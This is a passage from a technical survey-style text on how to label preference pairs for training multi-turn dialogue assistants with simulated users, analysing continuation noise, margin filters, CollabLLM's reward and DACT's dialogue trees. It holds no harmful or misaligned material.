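Even for a single pair, this is lowest at $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, so the model gains nothing by pushing the margin further. Robust DPO instead uses

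$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When labels flip at random with probability ε, the expected value of this expression equals the loss on correct labels. But the denominator multiplies the loss by 3 at an error rate of one third and by 5 at 40%, which magnifies the random variation between datasets.

Both corrections use one ε for every pair. For branched pairs the error rate depends on the gap, which the developer doesn't know, so a single value corrects clear choices too much and close ones too little. An overall figure is easy to estimate by labeling the same pairs twice with fresh continuations. If all pairs share the error rate ε, the two sets of labels will disagree on a fraction $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of them, so a disagreement of 44% would imply that one label in three is wrong.

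### More pairs or more continuations

With 240 continuations, a developer can label 120 pairs using one continuation per branch or 40 pairs using three. At a gap of 0.3, about 40 of the 120 labels would be wrong, compared with about 9 of the 40.

A set with 80 right labels and 40 wrong ones is about as strong as evidence as a set with 31 right and 9 wrong, even though the smaller set has a higher share of right labels. The two designs are equivalent when the gap between replies is small. With $n$ continuations per branch, the excess of right over wrong labels, as a share of all labels, grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the number of pairs falls as $1/n$. These effects cancel in a test of which reply is better in general.

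The number of different situations breaks the tie. Suppose the gap varies between prefixes with a standard deviation $\tau$. The variance of the estimated average gap over $N$ pairs is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}\right)$$

With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.070 for 120 pairs and 0.080 for 40. Repeated continuations do not reduce the variation between prefixes, so for a fixed number of continuations, using each prefix once is best. One continuation suits REFUEL's regression for the same reason.

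That conclusion changes if prefixes are expensive. Let $c_p$ be the cost of producing a prefix and its two candidates, and $c_c$ the cost of one continuation in both branches. The most economical number is

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)\,c_p}{\tau^2\,c_c}}$$

If the two costs are equal, this gives about 2.4 for the values above.

Skewed scores are the stronger reason to average continuations. In the example where B usually loses slightly and sometimes wins by a lot, 120 pairs with one continuation per branch would contain about 72 wrong labels, while 40 pairs with three per branch would contain about 9. A developer who knows that scores are pass/fail can reasonably prefer more pairs. One who uses a graded judge and hard labels should probably run at least a few continuations per branch and check how skewed the scores are.

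### Experiments that vary the number

The clearest experiment comes from mathematics. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to solve problems step by step. It estimated the value of each intermediate step by running continuations from that step to the end of the solution and taking the share that reached the right answer. With a model of 1.1 billion parameters, a single continuation already worked reasonably well, but accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose with three continuations and again with nine. More continuations made each round of training slower, but the model still reached a given accuracy sooner.

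Kazemnejad and colleagues argue from this that a developer with a capable model should put more compute into getting each update right instead of gathering more samples. Their result weighs against the calculation for 120 and 40 pairs, which counts only the evidence about an average preference. But their method reinforces each step in proportion to the estimated change in value, so it never turns a noisy difference into a hard label. All the randomness also came from the model being trained. Their estimates became more accurate towards the end of a solution, which they attribute to the later steps being more predictable. A conversation may not become more predictable as it goes on, because a user can bring up something new at any turn.

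The measurements by Kazemnejad and colleagues also show that the number of continuations needed depends heavily on the distribution of gaps. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of an average over 256 continuations, and with their default of nine continuations, 70 to 90% of estimates were correct. Nine pass/fail scores can average 4/9 or 5/9 but nothing in between, so no estimate could have been correct for a step with a success rate of exactly one half. The high figure must come largely from steps after which success or failure was nearly certain, and they did find that most steps hardly changed the chance of solving the problem. If most replies in a conversation matter as little, many branched pairs have a gap close to zero, and no realistic number of continuations will label them reliably.

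No known dialogue study varies only the number of continuations per reply. In the closest one, *Conversation Forests*, Savage (2025) trained models to interview simulated patients, with two questions per interview and another model making the diagnosis at the end. Each first question led to four continuations in branched training and one in linear training, and both methods produced 20 of the doctor's questions per case. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.2% on diagnosis after branched training, 45.4% after linear training and 45.1% before training. The corresponding scores for Ministral-8B were 48.8%, 36.2% and 45.5%.

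The comparison favours branching, but it changes several things at once. Twenty questions are enough for four trees, each with one first question and four second questions, or for ten linear interviews, each with one first and one second question. The branched version therefore had more final diagnoses to learn from (16 against 10) but fewer opening questions (4 against 10). The two versions also calculated relative scores differently. Ministral's linear training left it nine points below the untrained model, which suggests that something besides a lack of continuations also went wrong. Savage reports no repeated training runs that would show how stable these differences are.

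A developer can also save money by running shorter continuations. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) tested simulated conversations, with up to eight further user turns, as a substitute for online measurements of engagement. On its set of 1,000 conversations, judging only the final turn gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.5% after three simulated turns and 57.5% after eight. Longer continuations therefore aren't always more informative, although the experiment can't separate the effect of extra noise from that of the simulator becoming less realistic over more turns.

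Other methods avoid simulating full conversations with a language model. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes an assistant that plans its next turn with a simulated user who looks up answers in a table. Going from 10 to 100 simulations per turn raised planning time on one dataset only from 4.00 to 4.57 seconds. However, such a user lacks the unpredictability that makes repeated simulations necessary. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces full continuations with a model that predicts what users will do, such as whether they will return within some number of days. A predictor removes the noise of individual runs but may introduce its own errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a value network used to pick the best of five possible next steps did little better than chance for most of training.

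### Dropping pairs with small margins

The easiest way to clean a dataset is to discard pairs whose mean scores are close. Suppose a developer runs three continuations per branch, with σ = 0.5, and keeps only pairs whose means differ by more than 0.5. At a true gap of 0.3, about a third of pairs survive and the error rate falls from 23% to 7%. At a true gap of 0.1, 23% survive, and 30% of those are still wrong. Even with no true gap, 22% survive, because noise alone often produces a large difference between the observed means.

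A margin filter also keeps more pairs from prefixes where scores vary a lot, and it can reverse a preference because it keeps only large differences, even if they are rare. Suppose reply C scores 0.7 in 80% of continuations and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.56, so it is better than a reply that always scores 0.5. With one continuation per branch and a minimum margin of 0.3, the filter discards all of C's wins, which are by 0.2, and keeps all of its losses, which are by 0.5. Every remaining label is then wrong, however many pairs the developer collects. In the earlier example of a reply that usually loses slightly but sometimes wins by a lot, the same filter would keep only the wins, so every label would be right.

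*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a filter that requires three scores to agree. A judge scores a simulated health coach on three qualities, including empathy, and a reply counts as chosen only if it scores at least as high as the other reply on all three and higher on at least one. If the three scores had independent errors, this would discard three quarters of the pairs between equally good replies. But one judge produces all three scores from the same conversation, so a lucky continuation can raise them together. The filter also discards pairs in which one reply is much better on one quality and slightly worse on another.

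### Spending more on unclear pairs

A developer can instead start with a few continuations and add more only while the result is unclear. One way is to add up the score differences and stop when the total reaches 2.45 or −2.45. For a gap of 0.3 and σ = 0.5, this takes about nine continuations per branch on average, compared with 16 when the number is fixed in advance, and keeps the error below 5%.

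Without an upper limit, the rule runs the most continuations for the pairs that matter least. At a gap of 0.1, it runs about 15 continuations and still chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time. If the loss from a wrong choice equals the gap, going from one continuation to three reduces the expected loss by 0.031 at a gap of 0.3 but by only 0.004 at a gap of 0.1. Extra continuations are worth running for pairs that look close after a few runs but may still have a substantial gap. It is better to drop pairs that remain close after that, although dropping them introduces the biases just described.

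Some training methods already vary the number of continuations. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead from early turns than from late ones, so an early reply's score averages over more simulated endings. This is reasonable where an early reply leaves more of the conversation undecided, but it does not account for how close particular candidates are.

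*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, allocates continuations by task difficulty. If the agent usually succeeds at a task, a successful run gets one alternative continuation. For harder tasks and for failed runs, the method branches from earlier and earlier points until it finds a continuation with the opposite outcome or exhausts its budget. This suits the paper's purpose of contrasting whole continuations, but it would be a biased way to label a single reply, because a search that stops at the first success can make almost any reply look good. For example, a reply that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

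Adaptive sampling also must not change how the simulated user behaves. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* splits some of its test conversations at chosen points and continues them with user turns that differ as much as possible from the original. With 12 conversations per task, this raised the rate at which it found errors by about a fifth. The method is good for finding failures, but an average over deliberately unusual users doesn't estimate a reply's value for ordinary ones.

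### Widening the gap on purpose

The number of continuations a branch needs falls with the square of the gap, so making the two replies more different reduces that number more than any sampling rule does. At a gap of 0.6, four continuations per branch are enough for a 5% error.

*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only one continuation per branch. It continues two copies of a conversation for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both user and assistant. In the copy that will become the rejected example, a prompt alters each user request before the assistant sees it, so that the assistant gives a worse answer to the original request. The altered requests don't appear in the finished conversation. Because the other copy is better by construction, the method needs no judge or repeated sampling.

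Li and colleagues used about 31,000 such pairs, together with 73,000 ordinary ones, to train a reward model that scores whole conversations. They then had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each turn and used the reward model to pick one. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the margin usually grew with the number of candidates. Since the same Gemini model had written the training pairs, its own preferences may explain part of this result.

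The method has two drawbacks for DPO on single replies. First, the later turns of the rejected copy are also degraded, so its poor ending is weak evidence about the first reply. Second, the faults are artificial, so a model may learn to avoid mistakes it would never have made, when the choices it actually faces are close ones between two plausible replies of its own.

Changing the simulated user can also widen the gaps between replies' scores. Long and colleagues found that a coach trained with an unchanging simulated client soon stopped improving because, they explain, its candidate replies had all become good enough to receive similar scores. When they also trained the client to make the coach's job harder, the coach reached 4.25 on a five-point scale after 12 rounds, compared with 3.10 with the unchanging client. The test client came from the same joint training, which gave the jointly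 trained coach an advantage. A harder client also changes which population the labels are correct for, so the reply that works best on a client trained to be difficult may be the worse one for most people.

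## CollabLLM: three short continuations for each reply

CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, generates three continuations for each candidate reply and averages their scores. It stops each continuation after two more turns, whereas REFUEL ran its single continuation to the end of the conversation. Averaging reduces noise and stopping early saves money, but the score leaves out anything that would have happened after those two turns.

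### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu and colleagues call the average score of a reply its multiturn-aware reward. For a user with the hidden goal $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{MR}(s,y\mid g)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[R(s,y,c\mid g)\right]$$

where $c$ is a continuation. This is the value $Q$ for users who have that goal. In practice, Wu and colleagues average over a few sampled continuations of at most $w$ turns. They used three samples and $w=2$ for all their tasks. The score of one continuation has three parts:

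$$R=S-\min(\lambda T,\,1)+I$$

- $S$ is the task score, which compares the assistant's latest solution with a reference. For documents it is BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the text shares with an original article. For code it is whether the program passes its tests, and for maths whether the final answer is right.
- $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read and write. The factor $\lambda$ is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths.
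- $I$ is a language-model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

The token penalty can't exceed 1. For code and maths, it reaches that limit at 2,000 tokens, and further text doesn't increase it. In testing, the untrained model wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per maths conversation.

The interactivity rating matters more. The judge's marking scheme reserves the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a clarifying question can earn credit twice, for the better solution it leads to and for being a question. On the coding task, an extra half point of interactivity counts as much as a 50-point increase in the chance of passing the tests. In the document tests, BLEU differed by only about 0.06 between the best and worst models while interactivity differed by 0.46, so the interactivity rating could easily decide which reply wins.

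### How the replies become pairs

For the offline datasets, GPT-4o plays the assistant and GPT-4o-mini the user. The procedure builds a conversation and its preference pairs together:

1. Sample several replies to the current prefix.
2. Run three continuations of each reply, of up to two turns, and average their scores.
3. Rank the replies, and mark a higher one as chosen and a lower one as rejected.
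4. Add the chosen reply and the first simulated exchange from its continuation to the prefix. Repeat from step 1 until the conversation ends.

In the essay example, if the question about readers is preferred and the simulated user answers that the readers are about fourteen years old, the next comparison starts from that answer. Wu and colleagues built 500 conversations for each of the three tasks, with a total of 7,457 turns. Comparing two candidates at every turn, with three continuations for each, would require about 45,000 continuations.

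Step 4 reuses a simulation that the developer has already run, but it also affects which prefixes the data contains. Every prefix follows a chosen reply, so the assistant gets little practice at recovering from a bad one. A reply is chosen partly because its simulated users happened to be helpful, and a message from one of those users becomes part of the next prefix. Later comparisons will therefore tend to involve users who are more cooperative than average.

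Another problem with the offline scores is that they measure how well a conversation goes when GPT-4o continues it, but Wu and colleagues used the pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that may make less use of a user's answers. In their online version, the model being trained takes part in the simulations, which removes this mismatch.

### A user with a finished article

Besides opening with a vague request, as described earlier, the simulated user is prompted to occasionally misspell a word, give a wrong date or ask an unclear question. It should mention preferences, such as short answers in bullet points, and avoid small talk. If it is playing someone who knows little about the subject, it may overlook the assistant's errors. Before each message, the simulator writes down the assistant's current solution and what is still missing from it. It ends the conversation when it is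 satisfied or concludes that the assistant can't help.

In document editing, the simulator sees a finished article from Medium and is told not to copy it. The task score measures how closely the assistant's text resembles that article. Because it has the article, the simulated user can answer almost any question about tone, length or structure, whereas a person with only a rough idea may have no answer, or may change their mind after reading a draft. This difference probably makes clarifying questions look more useful than they are.

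Simulation can also underestimate how much a question helps. One participant in the later study with people praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". A simulated user whose article is already finished gains much less from such a question.

### What a two-turn window leaves out

A short window saves more in longer conversations. Running one continuation from every turn of a five-turn conversation to the end takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 further turns, while a window of two reduces this to 7. For a ten-turn conversation, the window reduces the total from 45 to 17. Wu and colleagues' training conversations averaged about five turns, so the window saved roughly 30% of the further turns, far less than the computation added by tripling the number of samples.

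In exchange, the score doesn't reflect anything after the second turn. Suppose the assistant in the essay example asks who the readers are and then how long the piece should be. After two further turns, the user has only a first draft. If the assistant had started with a draft, the user would have had time for two rounds of changes, so the immediate draft may score higher even if the questions would have led to a better essay. A reply can also score too high. A draft for adults may look fine after two turns and lose its advantage only when the user mentions the school newspaper in the fourth.

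The token penalty has the same limitation. A thorough reply that saves the user four later questions is penalized for its length, but gets no credit for any questions it prevents outside the window.

These errors are biases, so running more continuations doesn't remove them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* found that longer continuations can make the score less informative, so a short window has an advantage besides using less compute.

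Wu and colleagues compared windows of one, two and three turns on the document task, along with three rewards that used no continuations. They report that longer windows generally improved performance and efficiency, and chose two turns to limit the computation needed. But the BLEU scores for all six rewards were between 0.365 and 0.373, on a test set of 100 articles. Judged interactivity varied more, from 0.54 to 0.70. Without repeated training runs, such small differences in BLEU can't show whether two turns are better than one. Wu and colleagues also didn't test for benefits that take more than three turns to appear, or vary the number of samples.

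### The gap between chosen and rejected replies

Wu and colleagues report the average reward of the chosen and rejected replies in each dataset, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Task | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Deviation between continuations that would produce this difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.312 ± 0.104 | 0.246 ± 0.113 | 0.066 | 0.10 |
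| Coding | 0.494 ± 0.621 | 0.207 ± 0.763 | 0.287 | 0.44 |
| Maths | 0.863 ± 0.524 | 0.547 ± 0.502 | 0.316 | 0.49 |

The error rate depends on how much the score varies between continuations of the same reply, which the published figures don't include. On the coding task, the deviations of 0.621 and 0.763 are large compared with the difference of 0.287, but they describe how much scores vary from one reply to another. Some of that variation comes from the problems themselves. A problem's difficulty may raise or lower the scores of both replies to it, which doesn't affect the comparison between them.

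Suppose, for example, that this within-reply deviation is 0.7 and the true gap is 0.287 in every pair. The formula from the previous section then gives an error rate of about 31% with three continuations.

A deviation of 0.7 is probably too high, however, because the same noisy scores determined which reply counted as chosen. This inflates the published difference above the average true gap, even when the replies are equally good. If scores are normally distributed and each comparison involves two replies, a deviation of 0.7 would produce an average difference of 0.46 by chance alone, which is more than the difference in the data.

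If the standard deviation were 0.44, chance alone would produce the whole 0.287. That much noise is plausible, since a pass/fail outcome that succeeds a quarter of the time has a standard deviation of 0.43. The published averages could therefore come from labels that are mostly correct or from labels that are little better than coin flips. Rescoring a few hundred pairs with new continuations would show which is closer to the truth.

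### Offline and online DPO

Models trained on the labels improved, so the labels must contain some useful information. Wu and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B. The two baselines were this model without further training and the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. Offline DPO used the prepared pairs, and online DPO continued from the resulting model with new simulations. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the chosen replies, then trained it further with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses the scores instead of pairs. The table gives all scores as percentages.

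| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Coding: tests passed | Coding: interactivity | Maths: accuracy | Maths: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Imitation | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
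| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Both DPO models beat both baselines on every measure in the table, but the gains in task scores are modest. Wu and colleagues' headline figure of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements over the better baseline. The largest of these, 32% for maths, reflects 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25.

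The online DPO model did better than the offline one on all three tasks, solving two more maths problems. This may be because its simulations gave a better estimate of what Llama could do with a user's answer, but it also had more training. The PPO model did best on documents and coding but worse than both DPO models on maths, so the results don't show whether it is better to train on the size of the scores or only on which reply won.

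Interactivity improved much more than the task scores. Because training rewarded interactivity directly, this partly shows that the models learned to meet the criteria they were scored on. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so these results can't show how the models would perform with a different user.

A test on another dataset suggests that the models partly learned when to ask for clarification, but also learned to ask too often. Wu and colleagues took the model trained on coding with online DPO and gave it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. On their project page, Wu and colleagues write that asking isn't always better than answering, and that the reward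 should teach a model when to ask and when to answer.

### The study with 201 crowd workers

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the untrained model or the model prompted to ask questions. They did not know which assistant they were using. Participants rated the interaction every three turns and, at the end, rated both the document and the conversation on a ten-point scale.

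According to the paper's abstract, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. That matches the gap in how many people rated their document "very good", which was 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the untrained model. The difference in average ratings was much smaller. In a later article for Microsoft Research, Wu and colleagues report an advantage over the best baseline of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction. On the simulated document task, the two DPO models had raised judged interactivity by 20 to 30 percentage points over the prompted baseline.

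The groups were also small. The published percentages are consistent with 58 people using CollabLLM and 61 using the untrained model. At those sizes, the 17.6-point difference has a 95% interval from about 0 to 35 points. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of a difference in averages would be about 0.18, which is larger than either gain in average rating. The engagement result is a little stronger, as 63.8% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model.

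Participants spent 10.4% less time (129 seconds) with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the time saved may have come from shorter replies rather than fewer turns.

The instructions made the participants resemble the simulated user. Before starting, participants had to answer at least six planning questions about the document. Wu and colleagues then instructed them to reveal these notes gradually, make a genuine effort and answer the assistant's questions. The aim was to reproduce the common situation in which a user has only a rough idea, and the planning questions do that better than a finished article would. But the study left out people who ignore questions or lose patience and leave, and an assistant that asks a lot is most likely to do badly with them.

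Some participants were still annoyed. One complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given it. Another said that the prompted model kept asking the same questions "over and over", and a user of the untrained model objected that it agreed with almost everything. Wu and colleagues collected 180 comments on weaknesses across the three assistants but print only a few, so it isn't clear how often CollabLLM repeated questions. The training may do little to discourage repetition, because a simulated user can answer the same question twice without getting annoyed.

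The study shows that people can work productively with an assistant trained on simulated users, but it doesn't establish a large advantage. A later study with 283 participants, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, reports a win rate of only 51% for an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator, compared with 58% for one whose simulator had itself been trained.

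### Later uses of the recipe

verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, published a version of the method in September 2025. verl's *Recipe* (2025) still averages over repeated short continuations, but trains with GRPO on those averages instead of turning them into hard labels. Its maths example also sets the token penalty to a fifth of the original paper's value, which gives judged interactivity relatively more influence.

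*Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Amazon, used the pairs to test a different reward. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to recommend films. At each turn they sampled two replies and ran each conversation once, until it ended or reached five turns. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user, with a real conversation as a reference. The researchers first labelled the pairs with a version of CollabLLM's reward, which includes whether the assistant recommended the right film, and then relabelled them by how much each reply reduced the assistant's uncertainty.

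To measure uncertainty, they asked the assistant five times for a list of the five films the user would most like. If $p(r)$ is the share of places that film $r$ takes up in these lists, with more weight for higher places, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

The entropy is high when every list names different films and low when the lists agree. The reward is the entropy before the assistant's reply minus the entropy afterwards. Bai and colleagues measured the later entropy after the user's next message in one version and at the end of the conversation in another. In one example, two replies to a request for a comedy had similar interactivity scores, 0.9 and 0.8, but reduced the entropy by 1.728 and 0.733 bits. With five lists of five films, the largest possible reduction is 2.32 bits.

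Only the labels differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. On ReDial, a set of conversations about films, DPO with CollabLLM's labels led to the right film in 30.0% of simulated test conversations. The share rose to 31.6% with labels from the reduction after one user message and 32.8% with labels from the reduction by the end. Looking further ahead did not help on the smaller INSPIRED set, where the corresponding figures were 26.6%, 27.9% and 27.0%, but that set has only 99 test conversations, so a difference of one point is about one conversation.

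Surprisingly, labels made without the correct answer did at least as well as labels that used it. A likely explanation is that the labels that used the answer were noisier, since whether a single continuation reaches the right film depends heavily on luck. The entropy can reflect useful information even in a conversation that never reaches the right film.

The entropy reward has a bias of its own, though, because it doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified confidence. If the assistant suggests five films and then repeats them in all five lists, its entropy falls even if the user has revealed nothing. Bai and colleagues tested their models only with automatic measures and a simulated user, so they could not tell whether people would find the conversations more useful.

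## Dialogue trees: several user replies to every candidate

CollabLLM continues each candidate reply three times, and the three continuations share no turns after that reply. In a dialogue tree, the simulated user also answers each candidate several times, but the conversation branches again after each answer, so several continuations share the same user answer. A tree yields more comparisons per generated turn, but its scores are less independent because the continuations share turns.

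The most detailed example is DACT (dual-agent co-training), the health-coaching system that Long and colleagues published in May 2026. The coach practises motivational interviewing, a counselling style meant to draw out a client's own reasons for changing a habit. The coach and the client are separately trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model.

### How the tree grows

Each tree starts with the client's greeting, "Hi, there!", and a new client persona that describes a person's health, job, goals and difficulties. The tree then grows as follows.

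| Coach turn | What the developer samples | Dialogues after this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | one coach reply and one client answer per turn | 1 |
| 4 | three coach replies, then three client answers to each | 9 |
| 5 | one more exchange in each dialogue | 9 |
| 6 | three coach replies in each dialogue, then three client answers to each | 81 |
| 7–8 | one more exchange per turn in each dialogue | 81 |

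A finished tree has 81 dialogues of 17 utterances each. The coach produced three alternative replies at ten points in the tree, one at turn 4 and nine at turn 6.

Alternative replies at the same turn always lead to the same number of finished dialogues. Each reply at turn 4 leads to 27, and each reply at turn 6 leads to three. If alternatives had different numbers of dialogues, some averages would be noisier than others, and among equally good replies the noisiest average would be the most likely to be highest or lowest.

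### From marks to preference pairs

A language-model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marks every coach reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The first is whether the coach invites the client to voice reasons for change, the second is how safely it handles resistance and difficult feelings, and the third is empathy. The judge reads the dialogue up to that reply but nothing after it. DACT then works backwards from the ends of the tree and gives each utterance $n$ a value on each quality $d$:

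$$Q_d(n)=r_d(n)+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n'\in C(n)}Q_d(n')$$

Here $r_d(n)$ is the judge's mark, which is zero for client utterances, and $C(n)$ is the set of utterances that come directly after $n$. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.5. For the last utterance in a dialogue, $Q$ is just the mark. This $Q$ adds up the coach's marks from the current turn onwards, whereas REFUEL scores only the finished conversation.

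The formula applies the discount at client utterances as well as the coach's, so the coach's next turn counts for only 0.25 and the one after that for 0.0625. For a reply at turn 4, its own mark makes up about 75% of the total weight. If that reply leads a rival by one point, the coach's later marks would have to average more than three points lower than those following the rival to reverse the result, and the largest difference the scale allows is four. Even if the discount applied only once per exchange, the reply's own mark would make up 52% of the weight.

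Long and colleagues designed the averaging for cases such as an open question that earns a moderate mark but gets the client talking about change. With these weights, such a question will rarely outscore a reply with a higher immediate mark, so the simulated conversation mainly breaks ties. They don't report a run trained on the immediate marks alone, which would show how much the tree contributes.

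DACT keeps a pair only if the chosen reply is at least as good as the rejected one on all three values and better on one. Long and colleagues chose this rule because they know of no principled clinical basis for weighting one quality against another. The rule sets no minimum margin, so a tiny lead is enough.

About 50 to 70 of the 90 possible pairs in each round met the rule, far more than the quarter expected if the replies were equally good and their three values varied independently. Some replies may really be better in every respect, but pairs also met the rule because chance raised or lowered all three values together, or because the two replies tied exactly on one quality.

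### Why the leaves are not independent samples

The finished dialogues are the leaves of the tree. Suppose the simulated client answers a coach reply $b$ times, and each answer has $c$ continuations. Let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance that comes from the client's answer, and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance that comes from everything after it. The average score of the reply then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{b}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{bc}$$

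Adding continuations reduces only the second term. If a client's answer happens to be unusually helpful, all its continuations benefit, and averaging over them doesn't remove that advantage.

Take $\sigma_u^2=0.15$ and $\sigma_c^2=0.10$, which add up to 0.25, the largest possible variance of a pass/fail score. With two user answers and two continuations of each, the variance is 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.100, compared with 0.25/4 = 0.0625 for four independent continuations. The four continuations in the tree are therefore only as precise as 0.25/0.100 = 2.5 independent ones. At a gap of 0.3 between two candidate replies, the error rate is 25%, compared with 20% for four independent continuations. An unlimited number of continuations from the same two user answers would match no more than 3.3 independent ones.

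The same problem affects any sample that comes in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses it for test questions about the same passage. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as a single observation.

In DACT, this affects the replies at turn 4, each of which has 27 leaves but only three client answers. Without discounting, if the exchanges before turn 6, the coach's reply at turn 6, and everything afterwards contributed equal amounts of variance, the 27 leaves would be worth about six independent continuations. A reply at turn 6 has three client answers with one continuation each, so its three leaves are independent samples from that point in the conversation. Because 27 of the 30 possible pairs in a tree come from turn 6, most of DACT's labels are based on three continuations per reply, as CollabLLM's are.

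Sampling more coach replies doesn't make the estimated value of any one reply more accurate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, analysed a similar choice for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The main part of the noise in the estimated value of a piece of reasoning falls as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of answers sampled after it. Sampling only more pieces of reasoning never brings the noise below a fixed level. In experiments, four pieces of reasoning with four answers each did as well as, or slightly better than, 16 pieces with one answer each, and took less computation. The analysis assumes independent continuations, so in a dialogue tree $M$ corresponds to the number of client answers, not the number of leaves.

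### Shared turns and extra pairs

A tree does save computation. Let $k$ be the number of turns shared by continuations of the same client answer, including the answer, and $l$ the number of turns in each continuation after they split. The tree with two answers and two continuations of each then takes $2k+4l$ turns, while four independent continuations take $4k+4l$. If $k=l$, the tree takes 25% fewer turns but is worth 37.5% fewer independent samples. With the variances above, it provides more information per turn only if $k > 3l$.

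*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports that trees used roughly 16 to 38% fewer tokens than separate runs when training agents. By the calculation above, a reduction of that size may not make up for the lost independence if the only aim is to score one reply.

The stronger argument for trees is that they supply more pairs. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the difference in outcomes at every branching point is itself a preference signal. One DACT tree requires 468 generated utterances and supplies ten sets of three replies to compare. Building just the nine later sets from nine separate conversations would take 522 utterances.

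But the nine later sets all involve the same persona and the same first three exchanges. DACT grows three trees per round for 13 rounds, so the coach trains with at most 39 personas, although Long and colleagues had set aside 1,000 for training. This produces roughly 650 to 910 pairs in total. The same number of pairs from hundreds of different clients would probably teach the coach more about which replies work in general, since variation between clients doesn't average out within a tree.

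### Comparing replies to different prefixes

Long and colleagues write in their main text that they compare coach replies "at the same tree level". Turn 6 has 27 coach replies from nine different conversations. Comparing all of them would allow 351 pairs, 324 of which would contain replies to different prefixes. The appendix describes a narrower rule, under which the coach's three replies at one branching point are compared only with each other. The appendix's stated maximum of 30 pairs per tree fits only this rule, so DACT's coach pairs appear to share a prefix.

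A developer who followed the looser wording would get misleading labels. Suppose the client has just said in one conversation that she wants to start walking in the mornings, and in another that she feels like a failure. Under the judge's marking scheme, a good question about her motivation can earn a 5 in the first conversation but at most a 2 in the second. Comparing replies across the two conversations would therefore reward a reply for having the easier client.

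The DPO loss also requires both replies to share a prefix, because the term that depends on the prompt cancels only then. If the developer stored both replies under the first prefix, the model would learn to reject comforting words that nobody would have offered in that context.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* does compare runs across trees, because the few runs within one tree give an unreliable average. But it uses the average across trees as a baseline for reinforcement and doesn't pair individual replies, so differences between prefixes do less harm.

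### A client trained to be difficult

DACT trains the client on the same tree with the preferences reversed. From three client answers to the same coach reply, it chooses the one after which the coach does worse, again judged on all three qualities. DACT then trains both models with DPO and uses the new versions to generate the next round's trees.

The coach's values therefore come to measure how well it does with a difficult client instead of a typical one. This affects the labels only to a limited extent, because most of a reply's value comes from its own mark, but the difficult client also determines which situations the coach practises.

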